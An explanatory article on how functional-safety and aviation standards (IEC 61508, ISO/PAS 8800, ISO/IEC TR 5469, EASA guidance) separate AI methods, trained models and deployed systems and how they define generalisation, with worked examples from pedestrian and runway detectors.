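# How safety standards define generalisation and separate AI methods from trained models

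## What safety standards ask for and how a model is trained

Safety standards for machine learning set out what a developer has to show before a trained model may help run something that can hurt people, such as a car, an aircraft, a factory machine or a medical device. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program's behaviour comes from example data instead of rules written by a programmer. Most of these standards build on older ones for electronics and conventional software, and much of their difficulty arises because trained models do not meet the assumptions of the older standards.

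### Functional safety

The older standards derive from IEC 61508, a standard on functional safety that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes in several parts for industry in general. Its full text is only available for purchase, but the free preview of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a joint report by the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), reprints the main definitions. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that "depends on the correct functioning" of electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems and of other measures that reduce risk. A safety function is one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" of equipment with respect to one specific hazardous event.

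IEC (2022), a slide overview of the standard, gives the example of a pressure vessel. To stop the vessel from bursting, a valve has to open in two seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. Engineers get this requirement, which specifies what the safety function does, from a hazard analysis. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function has to be, which in this example is safety integrity level (SIL) 2 with a risk reduction factor of 150.

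There are four such levels. A SIL 1 function makes the harmful event 10 to 100 times rarer, and each higher level raises that range tenfold, up to 10,000 to 100,000 times for SIL 4. If an accident that kills one person would otherwise happen about once in 10 years, a function with a risk reduction factor of 80 reduces that to about once in 800 years, without making the accident less deadly. Cars use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D, with D the strictest. Aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL), with A the strictest.

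A safety function can fail randomly or systematically. Random hardware failures come from wear and tear, such as when a relay contact corrodes or a sensor stops working. Engineers can't predict when a given part will fail, but they can estimate a failure rate by counting failures across many parts. A systematic failure follows "in a deterministic way" from a cause such as a mistake in the specification or design, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can eliminate it. Every copy of the product has the same mistake. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, lists "some particular combination of inputs" among the possible triggers of such a fault. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic.

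According to IEC, designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random failures, and integrity levels were introduced because complex systems had made systematic failures so important. The slides cite a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. It traced 44% of the primary causes to the specification, 15% to design and implementation and 6% to installation and commissioning, so about two thirds of the failures were in place before the equipment entered service. The sample is small, but the order of the causes helps explain why functional safety puts so much work into documentation.

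### Why conventional assurance starts from written requirements

Testing alone cannot rule out systematic failures, because a program has far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Developers therefore also control the development process, where mistakes get in. The contents list of the committee draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), shows the usual order of work. Developers write the software safety requirements, design the architecture and the individual modules, and then write the code. They test each module, test the modules together, integrate the software with the hardware, and validate the whole against the safety requirements.

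Traceability means that each requirement must have code that implements it and a test that checks it, and each piece of code must have a requirement that justifies it. Tracing in both directions reveals requirements that were never implemented and code that does something nobody asked for. In the 2026 text of the same part, one table gives the traceability requirements for the entire software life cycle.

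The chain also gives engineers a reason to trust the program on inputs they never tested. If a line of code opens the valve whenever the pressure is at or above 2.6 bar, a reviewer can see that it will also do so at 2.73 bar. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has no such line. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters, and no single parameter can be traced to the requirement "detect pedestrians". ISO/IEC describe such functions as "less specification-driven" and more dependent on observed data, and they list the lack of an advance specification first among the problems with verifying AI. They also note that the mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and that some forbid it.

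### Systems that work as designed and are still unsafe

Functional safety starts from the idea that equipment is safe as long as its safety functions work correctly. This is not enough for systems that have to perceive their surroundings, because a function can be inadequate for conditions on the street even when nothing has broken. For example, an emergency braking system may have a working camera, a working processor and code that does exactly what its designers specified. The car will still fail to brake if the software does not recognise a pedestrian crossing behind a large umbrella.

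ISO 21448, a 2022 road vehicle standard, deals with this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It covers functions whose safety depends on situational awareness from sensors and processing algorithms. The main cases are emergency braking and automated driving.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies of AI systems in road vehicles. Its August 2024 draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. The draft also covers AI that optimises an engine control unit, which falls outside ISO 21448 because it does not perceive the vehicle's surroundings.

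A trained model's mistakes do not fit this scheme neatly. A model with fixed parameters that misreads a certain image will normally misread it every time, so the mistake looks systematic. Yet no one can list such mistakes in advance, and developers measure how often they occur, much as they would measure the failure rate of worn relays.

### How developers train a model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the process in unusual detail in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. One use case in the guidance is a landing aid that works from camera images, so the example here is a model that finds the runway in such images.

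Before training, the developers describe the conditions in which the model must work. This description is called the operational design domain. EASA defines it as a set of operating parameters with their ranges and distribution, where the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. For the runway model, the parameters might include altitude, time of day, weather, image brightness and the blur that vibration causes in the camera. EASA distinguishes this domain from the operational domain of the whole system, which is usually less detailed. For example, a description of where an aircraft may fly does not need a figure for camera blur.

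A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. Two collections of images can both range from clear skies to fog and still have very different distributions, if fog makes up a tenth of the first and a thousandth of the second. The distribution matters because a model usually learns common cases better than rare ones, and because an average error rate changes with the mix of cases.

The developers then choose a method and an architecture, for example a neural network with a certain number of layers. This choice fixes the model family, the set of all functions the network could compute with different parameter values. Training picks one function from this family. In supervised learning, the type EASA covers most fully, each training image has a label that gives the right answer. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label, and a learning algorithm repeatedly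 adjusts the parameters to reduce that difference.

Some settings do not come out of training, such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment. Developers choose these with a second collection, the validation data. They train several versions, compare them on the validation data, and repeat with other settings or even another type of model until the performance is good enough. (The word is a trap for newcomers. In functional safety, validation is the check of the finished system against its safety requirements.)

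Developers use a third collection, the test data, to measure the resulting model. It must not share any data points with the other two. EASA warns that developers who change the data or the settings after a poor test result may need a new test set. By adjusting the model in response to its test score, they are in effect fitting it to the test.

The separate collections guard against overfitting, in which a model matches its training data closely, including accidental details, and does worse on new data. The extreme case is a table that stores every training image with its label. It makes no mistakes on the training data but has no answer for any other image. A very flexible model family can behave almost like this table, while a very rigid one misses real patterns. EASA therefore wants a family that is complex enough to fit the task but not so complex that the result depends heavily on which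 examples were in the training set. Developers can also collect more data or add regularisation, which discourages needlessly complicated solutions. Separate test data will reveal overfitting, but if all three collections come from the same clear days, they will not reveal that the developers overlooked fog.

When the test results are good enough, the developers freeze the model. They make its parameters constants and remove the parts of the program needed only for training. EASA does not accept models that go on learning in service. According to ISO/IEC, continuous learning calls for caution because it moves the model's behaviour away from what engineers tested.

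The frozen model has to run on the product's processor. Engineers convert it to another file format and often change its arithmetic or shrink it to save memory and time. The version they install is the deployed model. It runs alongside ordinary software that prepares the images and processes the outputs. EASA asks developers to measure performance again on the test data after these changes.

Even with all these steps, the agency does not yet accept machine learning for functions whose failure would be most dangerous. For supervised learning, it will at first reject any machine learning component that includes items at DAL A or B. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels, it will accept nothing above DAL D.

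### Assurance arguments

Developers cannot trace a requirement to a parameter, so they have to justify the model another way, usually with an assurance argument. This is a structured case that a system is acceptably safe, in which developers link each claim to evidence and state their assumptions. For the runway model, the top claim might be that the detector is safe enough within its operational design domain. The supporting claims would be that the domain includes all the conditions the aircraft will meet, that the data cover the domain, and that the error rate on test data is low enough. Test reports and reviews of the data would be evidence. One assumption might be that aircraft in service carry the same type of camera that collected the images.

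The 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 explains that it takes this form because the uses of AI vary too much, and the technology moves too fast, for detailed requirements that would hold for every system. Each project therefore has to build its own argument. An annex gives an example for supervised learning and shows how to attach extra justification to a single assumption, inference or piece of evidence. This is also useful to critics, because an argument can have excellent test results that rest on a bad assumption.

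### Who writes the rules and how binding they are

Technical committees at ISO and IEC write the documents, and national standards bodies vote on them. Their joint committee on AI prepared the report on functional safety and AI systems, and a road-vehicle committee prepared ISO/PAS 8800. The current IEC 61508 dates from April 2010. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as its expected publication date. The new edition will not settle much about machine learning. The 2026 text of its general part includes a clarification on AI in the scope, but the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance.

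In aviation, industry experts do similar work through a joint working group on AI from SAE International, in the United States, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) examined whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning and outlined what a new standard would need.

These documents differ a good deal in force:

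- A technical report informs and contains no requirements that a company could conform to. ISO/IEC describe the purpose of theirs as "fostering awareness".
- A publicly available specification (the "PAS" in ISO/PAS 8800) can contain requirements, and a company can claim conformity with them. It reaches publication faster than a full International Standard, with less agreement behind it.
- An SAE recommended practice describes a way of working that industry experts endorse. SAE's 2021 document ranks below this, as an information report.
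- A binding rule comes from a legislature or a regulator, and a company that ignores it cannot lawfully sell or operate the product.

Every item above the last is voluntary in itself, but safety regulators use international standards to judge what is reasonable, or what the IEC calls "accepted good practice". *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a post by the consultancy Gofore, notes that no European directive has harmonised the standard, but that developers of critical electronics still use it widely, often with an outside assessor.

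European aviation documents range from advice to law. Stoppa (2025), in *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems*, lists them by institution: the European Commission issues regulations, EASA issues certification specifications and acceptable means of compliance, and EUROCAE issues technical documents. An acceptable means of compliance is a way of meeting a rule that EASA recognises in advance, though an applicant may propose a different one. A voluntary industry document can become the normal route to approval when EASA recognises it in this way.

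EASA's machine learning guidance is still advisory. The agency calls it a first set of objectives and does not regard it as definitive. But EASA has made it the basis for formal rulemaking, and in November 2025 proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to individual aviation domains.

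All of these bodies have to decide what counts as working on inputs that the model has not seen. A developer might offer a number, such as a limit on how much worse the model can do in service than in training, or might argue that the data cover the operating conditions well enough. The bodies also have to decide what the safety claim is about. It could be about neural networks as a kind of technology, the process that trained a particular network, or the one set of parameters that now runs on the product's processor.

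## The terms for methods, trained models and deployed systems

The claim "the neural network recognises pedestrians reliably" could be about neural networks in general, the network that one training run produced, or the software that runs in a car. Evidence for one of these claims may be useless for the others.

An AI method is a type of AI model, such as a neural network or a support vector machine, before anyone has trained a particular one. A learning algorithm then produces the trained model, which engineers convert into the deployed model. Standards bodies separate these stages differently, and some use one name for two stages.

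### A pedestrian detector built in two ways

Suppose a company needs a pedestrian detector for emergency braking. The detector classifies many overlapping windows of 64 by 128 pixels in each camera image as containing a pedestrian or not. One team builds it with a support vector machine and another with a convolutional network.

The first team starts by writing ordinary code that describes a window by its edges, using steps designed entirely by people. The code divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and measures how strongly the edges in each cell run in each of nine directions. It then groups the cells into overlapping blocks of four and evens out the contrast within each block. The 7 by 15 blocks have 36 numbers each, which makes 3,780 features.

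The support vector machine gives each feature a weight and adds up the result. If φ(x) stands for the features of window x, the score is

f(x) = w · φ(x) + b

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "pedestrian". The learning algorithm looks for the w and b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is +1 for a training window with a pedestrian and −1 for one without. The sum penalises every training window that falls on the wrong side of the dividing line or too close to it. The first term keeps the weights small, which keeps the gap between the two groups wide, and C sets the balance between the two aims. This problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a solution that only looks best locally. Any correct solver will find the same weights from the same data.

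The second team writes no feature code. Its network passes the pixels through layers of small filters, and training sets the filters. One layer that applies 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels to 64 channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights, nearly ten times as many as the whole support vector machine. The learning algorithm, gradient descent, starts from random weights and reduces the loss in many thousands of small steps. Because the loss is not convex, two runs with different random starts will normally end in different networks, even with identical data.

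| | Support vector machine | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| AI method | Support vector machine on hand-designed edge features | Convolutional network on pixels |
| Model family | All weighted sums of the 3,780 features plus a constant | All functions that the chosen layers can compute |
| Learning algorithm | A solver for the convex problem | Gradient descent from a random start |
| Trained model | 3,781 fixed numbers | Often millions of fixed weights |
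| Deployed model | The same numbers, rounded for the car's processor | The network after rounding and other changes for the processor |
| Ordinary software around it | Image preparation, feature code, merging of overlapping detections | Image preparation, merging of overlapping detections |

### Names for the kind of AI

ISO/PAS 8800 uses the term "AI method" much as above. It treats machine learning as a subclass of AI methods and gives deep neural networks as an example of a specific method, so the term can be very broad or fairly narrow. Both detectors use AI methods in this sense.

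The same specification also uses the term "AI technology", whose relation to "AI method" is less clear. ISO's published contents list includes a clause on the "AI technologies of a ML model", which suggests that one model can combine several technologies. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the specification to a road sign detector. Under one of the requirements he works from, developers must justify that the selected "AI technologies and AI methods" can fulfil the safety requirements. The two terms are apparently not synonyms. Perhaps the method is the general type of model and the technologies are what developers build it from.

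ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on functional safety, defines AI technology as "technology used to implement an AI model". It treats machine learning as a whole as one such technology. Its heading "Technology elements for AI model creation and execution" suggests an even wider sense, which would include gradient descent because it helps to create a model. The support vector machine, the convolutional network and the two learning algorithms could all be AI technologies. The scope of the term matters because the report sorts AI technologies into classes by how far existing safety standards can apply to them.

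ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (22989, published in 2022) is the general vocabulary that the other ISO and IEC documents build on. It lists neural networks, Bayesian networks, decision trees and support vector machines under "Examples of machine learning algorithms", so an algorithm in this sense is a kind of AI. But it also describes a sample as a data element that a machine learning algorithm processes in quantities, which sounds more like the training procedure. A third ISO/IEC document, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Overview of computational approaches for AI systems*, uses "computational approaches" as its general term and also lists neural networks under algorithms and techniques.

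EASA separates the two ideas better. It asks developers to record their choice of "model family" separately from their choice of learning algorithm. Its glossary has no entry for model family, but a formula elsewhere in the guidance shows that the term means a set of functions. The formula uses the model family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which only a set of functions can have. The VC dimension is the largest number of data points that the functions can sort into two groups in every possible way. For the weighted sums in the first detector, it is at most 3,781. "Convolutional network" has no VC dimension until somebody specifies the layers, so it is not yet a model family.

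A support vector machine doesn't divide neatly into a model family and a learning algorithm. Logistic regression can use the same weighted sums of the same features, so that the model families are identical and only the loss function differs, yet engineers regard the two as separate methods. The name "convolutional network", by contrast, describes the functions and leaves the learning algorithm open. A list of AI methods therefore mixes differences between functions with differences between training procedures, so both the functions and the training procedure have to be named in a safety argument.

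### What counts as a model

The ISO/IEC general vocabulary defines a model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon, process or data". The wording comes from a 2006 standard, with "or data" added. TR 5469 uses the same definition and changes only the name, from "model" to "AI model".

The definition of AI model does not require learning, parameters or a computer. It covers the trained pedestrian detector, but also the same network with its random starting weights, a diagram of its layers, or a formula for braking distance that an engineer wrote by hand. Read literally, it even covers a road map. The definition of AI technology has the same problem because it depends on the definition of AI model.

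TR 5469's wide definition of an AI model may be deliberate, because the report is intended to cover more than machine learning. It mentions applied statistics and estimation theory as AI technologies that have helped robotics. It also contrasts models that rest on a known scientific relationship with models of things that nobody can describe scientifically. A wide definition does little harm in a report meant to raise awareness, but it is a weakness in a safety claim, because "the AI model can tell pedestrians from lamp posts" might be true of the design and false of the weights in the car.

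EASA defines a machine learning model more narrowly, as "a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs", with parameters that training determines. This term covers the function both before and after training, so EASA adds the narrower terms "trained model", for the result of the training phase, and "inference model", for the version adapted to the target hardware.

"Neural network" remains ambiguous even in this glossary. EASA describes one as a graph of connected nodes whose connections have weights, which fits both a network design and a particular network with all its weights fixed. An engineer may say that the company chose a neural network, meaning the method, and then that the neural network missed a cyclist, meaning the trained model. This causes no confusion in conversation, but in an assurance argument, a writer may inadvertently cite the proven record of neural networks in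 general where evidence about the particular network is needed.

Authors also disagree about what developers train. In the general vocabulary, ISO/IEC write that datasets can train a machine learning algorithm, define continuous learning as incremental training of an AI system, and use the heading "Trained model". *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of aviation certification, uses "trained algorithm" for a mathematical expression made of weights and biases, which is a trained model. EASA is usually careful with these terms, but in one example in its glossary, an attacker teaches an "image recognition algorithm" to mistake helicopters for aircraft.

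For the convolutional detector, the training method and the trained model are very different. Gradient descent is a short piece of code that works the same way for almost any network and is used only during development. A company could check every line of that code without learning whether the trained network detects pedestrians at dusk.

#### Models that contain their training data

Nearest-neighbour methods are another test case for the definitions. A nearest-neighbour detector stores every training window with its label. To classify a new window, it finds the stored windows with the most similar features, for example the closest five, and takes a majority vote of their labels. It works like a table of memorised answers with a rule for inputs that are not in the table.

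EASA's definition of a model still works if the stored windows count as the parameters. Training then consists of copying files. With 100,000 windows, 3,780 features each and four bytes per number, the trained model takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, nearly all of it training data. If the detector uses only the closest window, it will make no mistakes on its training data, because each window is its own nearest neighbour (unless identical windows have different labels). Its error on the training data is therefore not evidence of how well it generalises.

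Several distinctions that are clear for the convolutional network are less clear for a nearest-neighbour detector. Correcting a wrong label is normally a change to the data, and it affects the product only after the model is retrained. In a nearest-neighbour detector, the correction changes the trained model directly. Deleting stored windows to save memory is both a change to the data and a conversion for the hardware. If the car adds one new labelled window to its memory, it has learned in service without anything that looks like a training run. EASA's ban on learning in operation would have to cover this, because the agency defines such learning by the continuous updating of parameters.

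Some support vector machines keep part of the training set in the trained model. The version above keeps only weights, but versions that compare inputs with a similarity function keep the training examples called "support vectors", which give the method its name. Standards that require separate control of data and models can still apply to these methods, but they need to state which rules govern an example that is both training data and part of the model.

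### From the trained model to the product

EASA distinguishes trained models from inference models, but the boundary is not sharp. The agency treats pruning (removing less useful weights) and rounding weights as optimisations that developers should assess during the training stage, even when these changes are needed only because the onboard hardware is limited. A pruned network still in the laboratory therefore counts as a trained model because of its stage in the process, although its purpose is close to that of an inference model.

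EASA places the model within a hierarchy. An AI-based system contains at least one AI-based subsystem, which contains at least one "AI/ML constituent". The constituent is a bounded group of hardware or software items that support one function of the subsystem. At least one item must contain a machine learning model, and the group also includes the ordinary software that prepares the inputs and processes the outputs. EASA found it needed this level between the system and the single item. The draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 uses the term "machine learning constituent" for the same kind of unit.

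The pedestrian detectors show why the extra level helps. In the first detector, hand-written code finds the edges, and existing software standards can cover it. In the second, the filters that find edges are learned as part of the trained model. Comparing the two trained models would be unfair, since one works on 3,780 features and the other on pixels. But the two constituents have the same input and output, so a company can compare their error rates fairly.

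In its specification for cars, ISO uses the broad term "AI element" and gives the trained AI model and the AI system as examples. In the introduction, however, ISO writes that the AI elements of a vehicle system are "referred to as AI systems". The AI system is therefore one kind of AI element in the first passage and equivalent to an AI element in the second. Both uses are understandable, because the AI system is one part of the vehicle but the whole system for the people who train the model. But a requirement on "the AI system" needs a drawing that shows the system's boundary.

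Hawkins describes an AI system that prepares the image from a car's camera, marks where objects appear, and then classifies each object. The preparation step may normalise the light level or reject an image that is too dark or too noisy. A larger "encompassing system" combines the results with other information and decides what the car should do.

Even this careful example uses its terms inconsistently. Two of the safety requirements refer to "the ML component". The third, that stop signs must be located to within 1.2 metres, is introduced as another requirement for the ML component, but its text refers to "the AI system".

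The choice can change the verdict. One requirement is that the component must detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of the frames in which there is one within 80 metres. Suppose that the preparation step rejects 3% of those frames and the trained model finds the sign in 96% of the rest. Counted over the frames that reach it, the model passes. Counted over all frames, the AI system finds the sign in 0.97 × 0.96, or 93.1%, and fails. (Rejecting a bad image may still be the safe choice, if the car responds by slowing down.)

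In the general vocabulary, ISO/IEC define an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs" such as forecasts or decisions for objectives that people have set. They address how it does so only in a note, where they mention that the system can use various AI techniques to develop a model. On its own, the definition would include the pressure vessel's safety program, which decides to open a valve at 2.6 bar. They define an "AI component" as a functional element of an AI system and don't require it to contain a model.

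The European Commission tried to avoid this problem in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act by adding a list of techniques, which comprises machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches. EASA follows the proposal and counts a system as AI-based only if it uses at least one of these techniques, so whether a product counts as AI depends partly on its method. The EU dropped the list from the Act it adopted in 2024, so EASA's cross-reference is out of date. The Act also has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A network that only detects pedestrians is not a general-purpose model.

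The table shows the closest term in each document for each stage of the pedestrian detector. In several cells the fit is loose.

| Stage | ISO/IEC 22989 | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO/PAS 8800 | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine or convolutional network as a kind | Machine learning algorithm | AI technology | AI method | Model family, once the architecture is fixed |
| Convex solver or gradient descent | Machine learning algorithm | AI technology | Probably AI technology | Learning algorithm |
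| Detector with fixed parameters | Model, trained model | AI model | Trained AI model | Trained model |
| Detector converted for the car | Model | AI model | AI element | Inference model |
| Detector with its image processing | AI component | AI subsystem | AI system | AI/ML constituent |
| Emergency braking as a whole | AI system | Safety-related system | Encompassing system | AI-based system |

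"AI system" means the whole braking function in one column and the detector with its image processing in another, although ISO adopts the general vocabulary's definitions wherever they don't conflict with safety terms. ISO/PAS 8800 includes a clause that maps the levels of the different standards onto each other. ISO has marked the specification for revision. In October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define the vocabulary for a planned series of standards. Its registered scope replaces the earlier list of output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors with the simpler term "AI errors".

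### Which claims fit which object

A claim about a method concerns a set of functions, such as that at least one of them performs the task or that all of them have a certain property. A claim about a trained model concerns only one function and requires different evidence.

Expressive power, the range of functions that a model family includes, is a property of the method and its architecture together. For example, a linear support vector machine classifies inputs using a weighted sum of their features. If there are two features, each either high or low, and a pedestrian is present when exactly one is high, no choice of weights classifies more than three of the four combinations correctly. A company can therefore reject this design without training anything.

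Positive results about expressive power are much weaker. A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. Some set of weights would therefore make a good pedestrian detector, if such a function can describe the task, but this does not guarantee that gradient descent will find those weights from the company's data. The requirement in ISO/PAS 8800 that the chosen methods be "capable" of fulfilling the safety requirements has the same limitation. Hawkins lists it next to a separate requirement that developers allocate the safety requirements to AI components, which must then fulfil them.

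The method also determines which proofs are available. For the weighted sum, changing the features changes the score by at most ‖w‖ times the size of the change. If training produced weights with ‖w‖ = 2, a change of 0.1 moves the score by at most 0.2, and a window that scores 0.5 will still count as a pedestrian. The inequality holds for every model in the family, but the value 2 comes from one trained model. A similar argument for a deep network multiplies the effects of the layers. If each of ten layers can at most double a disturbance, the bound for the network is a factor of 1,024, which is correct but usually too loose to be useful. Sharper techniques for networks need much more computation and have to work on the actual weights.

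EASA calls this property stability of the model and defines it to mean that if two inputs differ by less than δ, their outputs must differ by less than ε. The definition works for scores, but a detector that outputs only yes or no can't satisfy it everywhere, because an arbitrarily small change to an input on the border between the two can flip the output. Developers have to apply the definition to the score or restrict it to inputs away from the border.

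EASA separately defines stability of the learning algorithm, meaning that small changes in the training data cause only small changes in the resulting model. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) refers to the same pair as "algorithm robustness" and "model robustness", following earlier work by EASA and the company Daedalean. Neither kind of stability implies the other. An algorithm that returns the same erratic function whatever the training data is perfectly stable, but its model is not. Another algorithm might switch between two smooth functions because of a single training image, in which case each model would be stable but the algorithm would not. To test the algorithm, the company has to train repeatedly on altered data, whereas it tests the model by altering the inputs and keeping the parameters fixed.

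This difference causes the most trouble with generalisation. EASA's glossary defines generalisation as the learning algorithm's ability to produce models that do well on unseen data. In the main text, the trained models are supposed to generalise, and in the definition of learning assurance, the constituent has to. Suppose the second team trains its network 20 times with different random starts. In 19 cases the network misses 2% of pedestrians, and in one case it misses 9%. The average is 2.35%, so the algorithm looks good. But each car gets only one network, and if the company installs the bad one, its cars miss 9% of pedestrians.

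An error rate therefore applies to one trained model on a particular mix of inputs. General facts about convolutional networks can't establish whether a particular detector will detect a pedestrian behind an umbrella in a given image. Engineers have to run the trained model on that image or prove from its weights what it will output.

Different measures of speed can be determined at different stages. An ordinary convolutional network performs the same number of multiplications for every window, and engineers can count them as soon as the layers are fixed. For a support vector machine that stores training examples, the number depends on how many examples the learning algorithm kept, so it is unknown until training ends. The time in milliseconds depends on the processor, so it is a property of the deployed model.

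Some claims make sense only for the system. The safety analysis for Hawkins's road sign detector starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The car gets many frames of each sign, so a single missed frame is rarely dangerous. If the trained model misses the sign in 5% of frames and the misses are independent, it misses three frames in a row about once in 8,000 cases. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because a branch that hides part of the sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. The system's error rate therefore depends on how the misses cluster, which the model's average error rate doesn't show.

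## How standards define generalisation

Engineers say that a model generalises if it works on inputs that were not used to build it. A standard has to be more exact, because developers can mean different things when they claim that a model generalises. The published definitions differ over which inputs count as new and over whether generalisation is a property of a training method or of a single model. None of them specifies how well the model has to perform.

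### The published wording

EASA has the fullest definition. Its glossary defines generalisation capability as a learning algorithm's ability "to produce models that perform well on unseen data encountered during the operational phase", and limits the unseen data to data "from the same distribution as the training data set".

Slides from EASA (2024) about MLEAP, a research project on how to approve machine learning in aviation, define generalisation more loosely and do not mention a distribution. They describe it as the ability of AI to "scale up to unseen data during training", which presumably means data that the model did not see in training.

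The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) is guidance for European space projects from ECSS, a joint body of space agencies and industry associations. It never properly defines generalisation, although its glossary has entries for overfitting, underfitting and robustness. It uses the word in passing when it explains why machine learning is hard to verify, and says that developers try to teach a model to "estimate quantitative values outside of dataset from which the model has been created". Taken literally, "quantitative" would exclude a detector that only answers yes or no. Later, the handbook advises developers to test the model on held-out data and calls the result an "indication" of its generalisation capabilities.

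For road vehicles, the definitions clause of ISO/PAS 8800 is only in the paid version, so the free documents do not show whether the specification defines generalisation. Its contents list has headings for testing AI components and for evaluating safety-related performance, but no heading mentions generalisation. The August 2024 draft puts out-of-distribution data next to distributional shift and lists robust learning separately, among the training measures.

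*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), which applies the specification, does refer to generalisation. It lists a limited ability to generalise to new operating conditions as one reason an AI system might not meet its safety requirements. This is a wider idea than the aviation glossary's definition, which requires new data to come from the same distribution as the old data.

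### The generalisation gap

EASA also defines a number, the generalisation gap, in its guidance on objective LM-04. (LM stands for the learning management part of its process.)

G(f, D_train) = |E_out(f, m) − E_in(f, D_train, m)|

- f is the trained model.
- D_train is the data set that trained it.
- m is the error metric, the rule for counting mistakes, such as the share of images in which the model misses the runway.
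- E_in is the in-sample error, which the formula's legend gives as the model's error on its training data.
- E_out is the out-of-sample error, the error to expect in operation.
- G is the gap between the two errors.

Developers can calculate E_in exactly but can only estimate E_out, because most of the inputs it covers do not exist yet. Under LM-04, they should therefore provide a bound, a statement that the gap between E_in and E_out is probably smaller than a chosen size.

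A model with a small generalisation gap can still perform badly. A runway detector that misses the runway in 40% of its training images and in 40% of images in operation would have a gap of zero, but it would be useless. A second detector that makes no mistakes on its training data and misses 1% of runways in operation would be better and may well be acceptable, even though its gap is larger, at one percentage point.

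The gap also does not show whether the 40% comes from a poor model or a hard task. To find out, ECSS suggests comparing the model's performance with the best that any model could reach. Developers can approximate that limit by giving the same task to experts. If experts misread 38% of the images, more training will not help much and the aircraft needs a better camera.

Because the formula takes the absolute value, it treats improvement and deterioration alike. A detector that goes from 6% error in training to 3% in operation has the same gap as one that goes from 6% to 9%. Error can easily fall in operation because developers often add blur or noise to training images, which makes them harder than real ones. Only deterioration matters for safety, so a signed difference would be more useful.

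The choice of metric m can greatly change the generalisation gap. Suppose a pedestrian detector makes no mistakes in training. In operation, one window in 100 contains a pedestrian, and the detector misses 20% of these but never raises a false alarm. Its error over all windows is 0.2%, so the gap is 0.2 percentage points. Over only the windows with a pedestrian, the gap is 20 points. Both calculations follow the formula, so a gap means little unless the developer also states the metric.

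#### The missing distribution

EASA describes the training data as sampled from the input space, χ, and writes its probability statement in the same way. The glossary defines the input space as the set of inputs that the function accepts. A set does not specify how likely each of its members is, just as a list of the numbers on a die does not show whether the die is loaded.

Suppose the runway detector misses 1% of runways in clear air and 20% in fog. If fog occurs in 1% of approaches, the expected operational error, E_out, is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20%, or 1.19%. If fog occurs in 10% of approaches, the error is 2.9%. If the two conditions are equally common, it is 10.5%. The model and the input space are the same in all three cases, so E_out is undefined until someone specifies how often each input occurs.

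The operational design domain comes with a distribution, so it can supply most of what is missing, and a careful developer can read χ as shorthand for it. EASA's guidance on representative data is less helpful because it calls for data sampled from the input space "uniformly (according to the right distribution)". A uniform sample gives every input equal weight, which the right distribution for an airport almost never does, so the words in brackets presumably take priority.

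Even then, the domain describes only the parameters that someone has listed. The agency concedes that nobody can specify every possible image background. Two image collections could therefore match on altitude, weather and brightness but still have different distributions, because one shows runways next to cities and the other next to farmland.

### Where the definitions disagree

| | EASA's glossary | EASA's gap formula | MLEAP slides | ECSS |
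|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which earlier use makes data "seen" | Any use during development | Training | Training | Creating the model; tuning is unclear |
| Source of the new data | Same distribution as the training data | Operation | Not stated | Outside the original data set |
| Property of | Learning algorithm | Trained model | AI in general | Model |
| Threshold | "Perform well" | None | None | None in the definition |

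#### Data can influence a model without training it

Suppose developers train 100 detectors that all have a true error rate of 10%, and compare them on 200 validation images. If the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, the best of them will have a validation error of about 5% by luck alone. The developers never trained on those images, but they used them to choose the best detector, so its validation error is only about half its true error rate. Under the wording in the MLEAP slides, the validation images would still count as unseen.

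EASA's glossary is much stricter and defines out-of-sample data as data that nobody saw during development and that the model processes in operation. Even the test data are in-sample by this definition, so a test score only estimates how well the model generalises.

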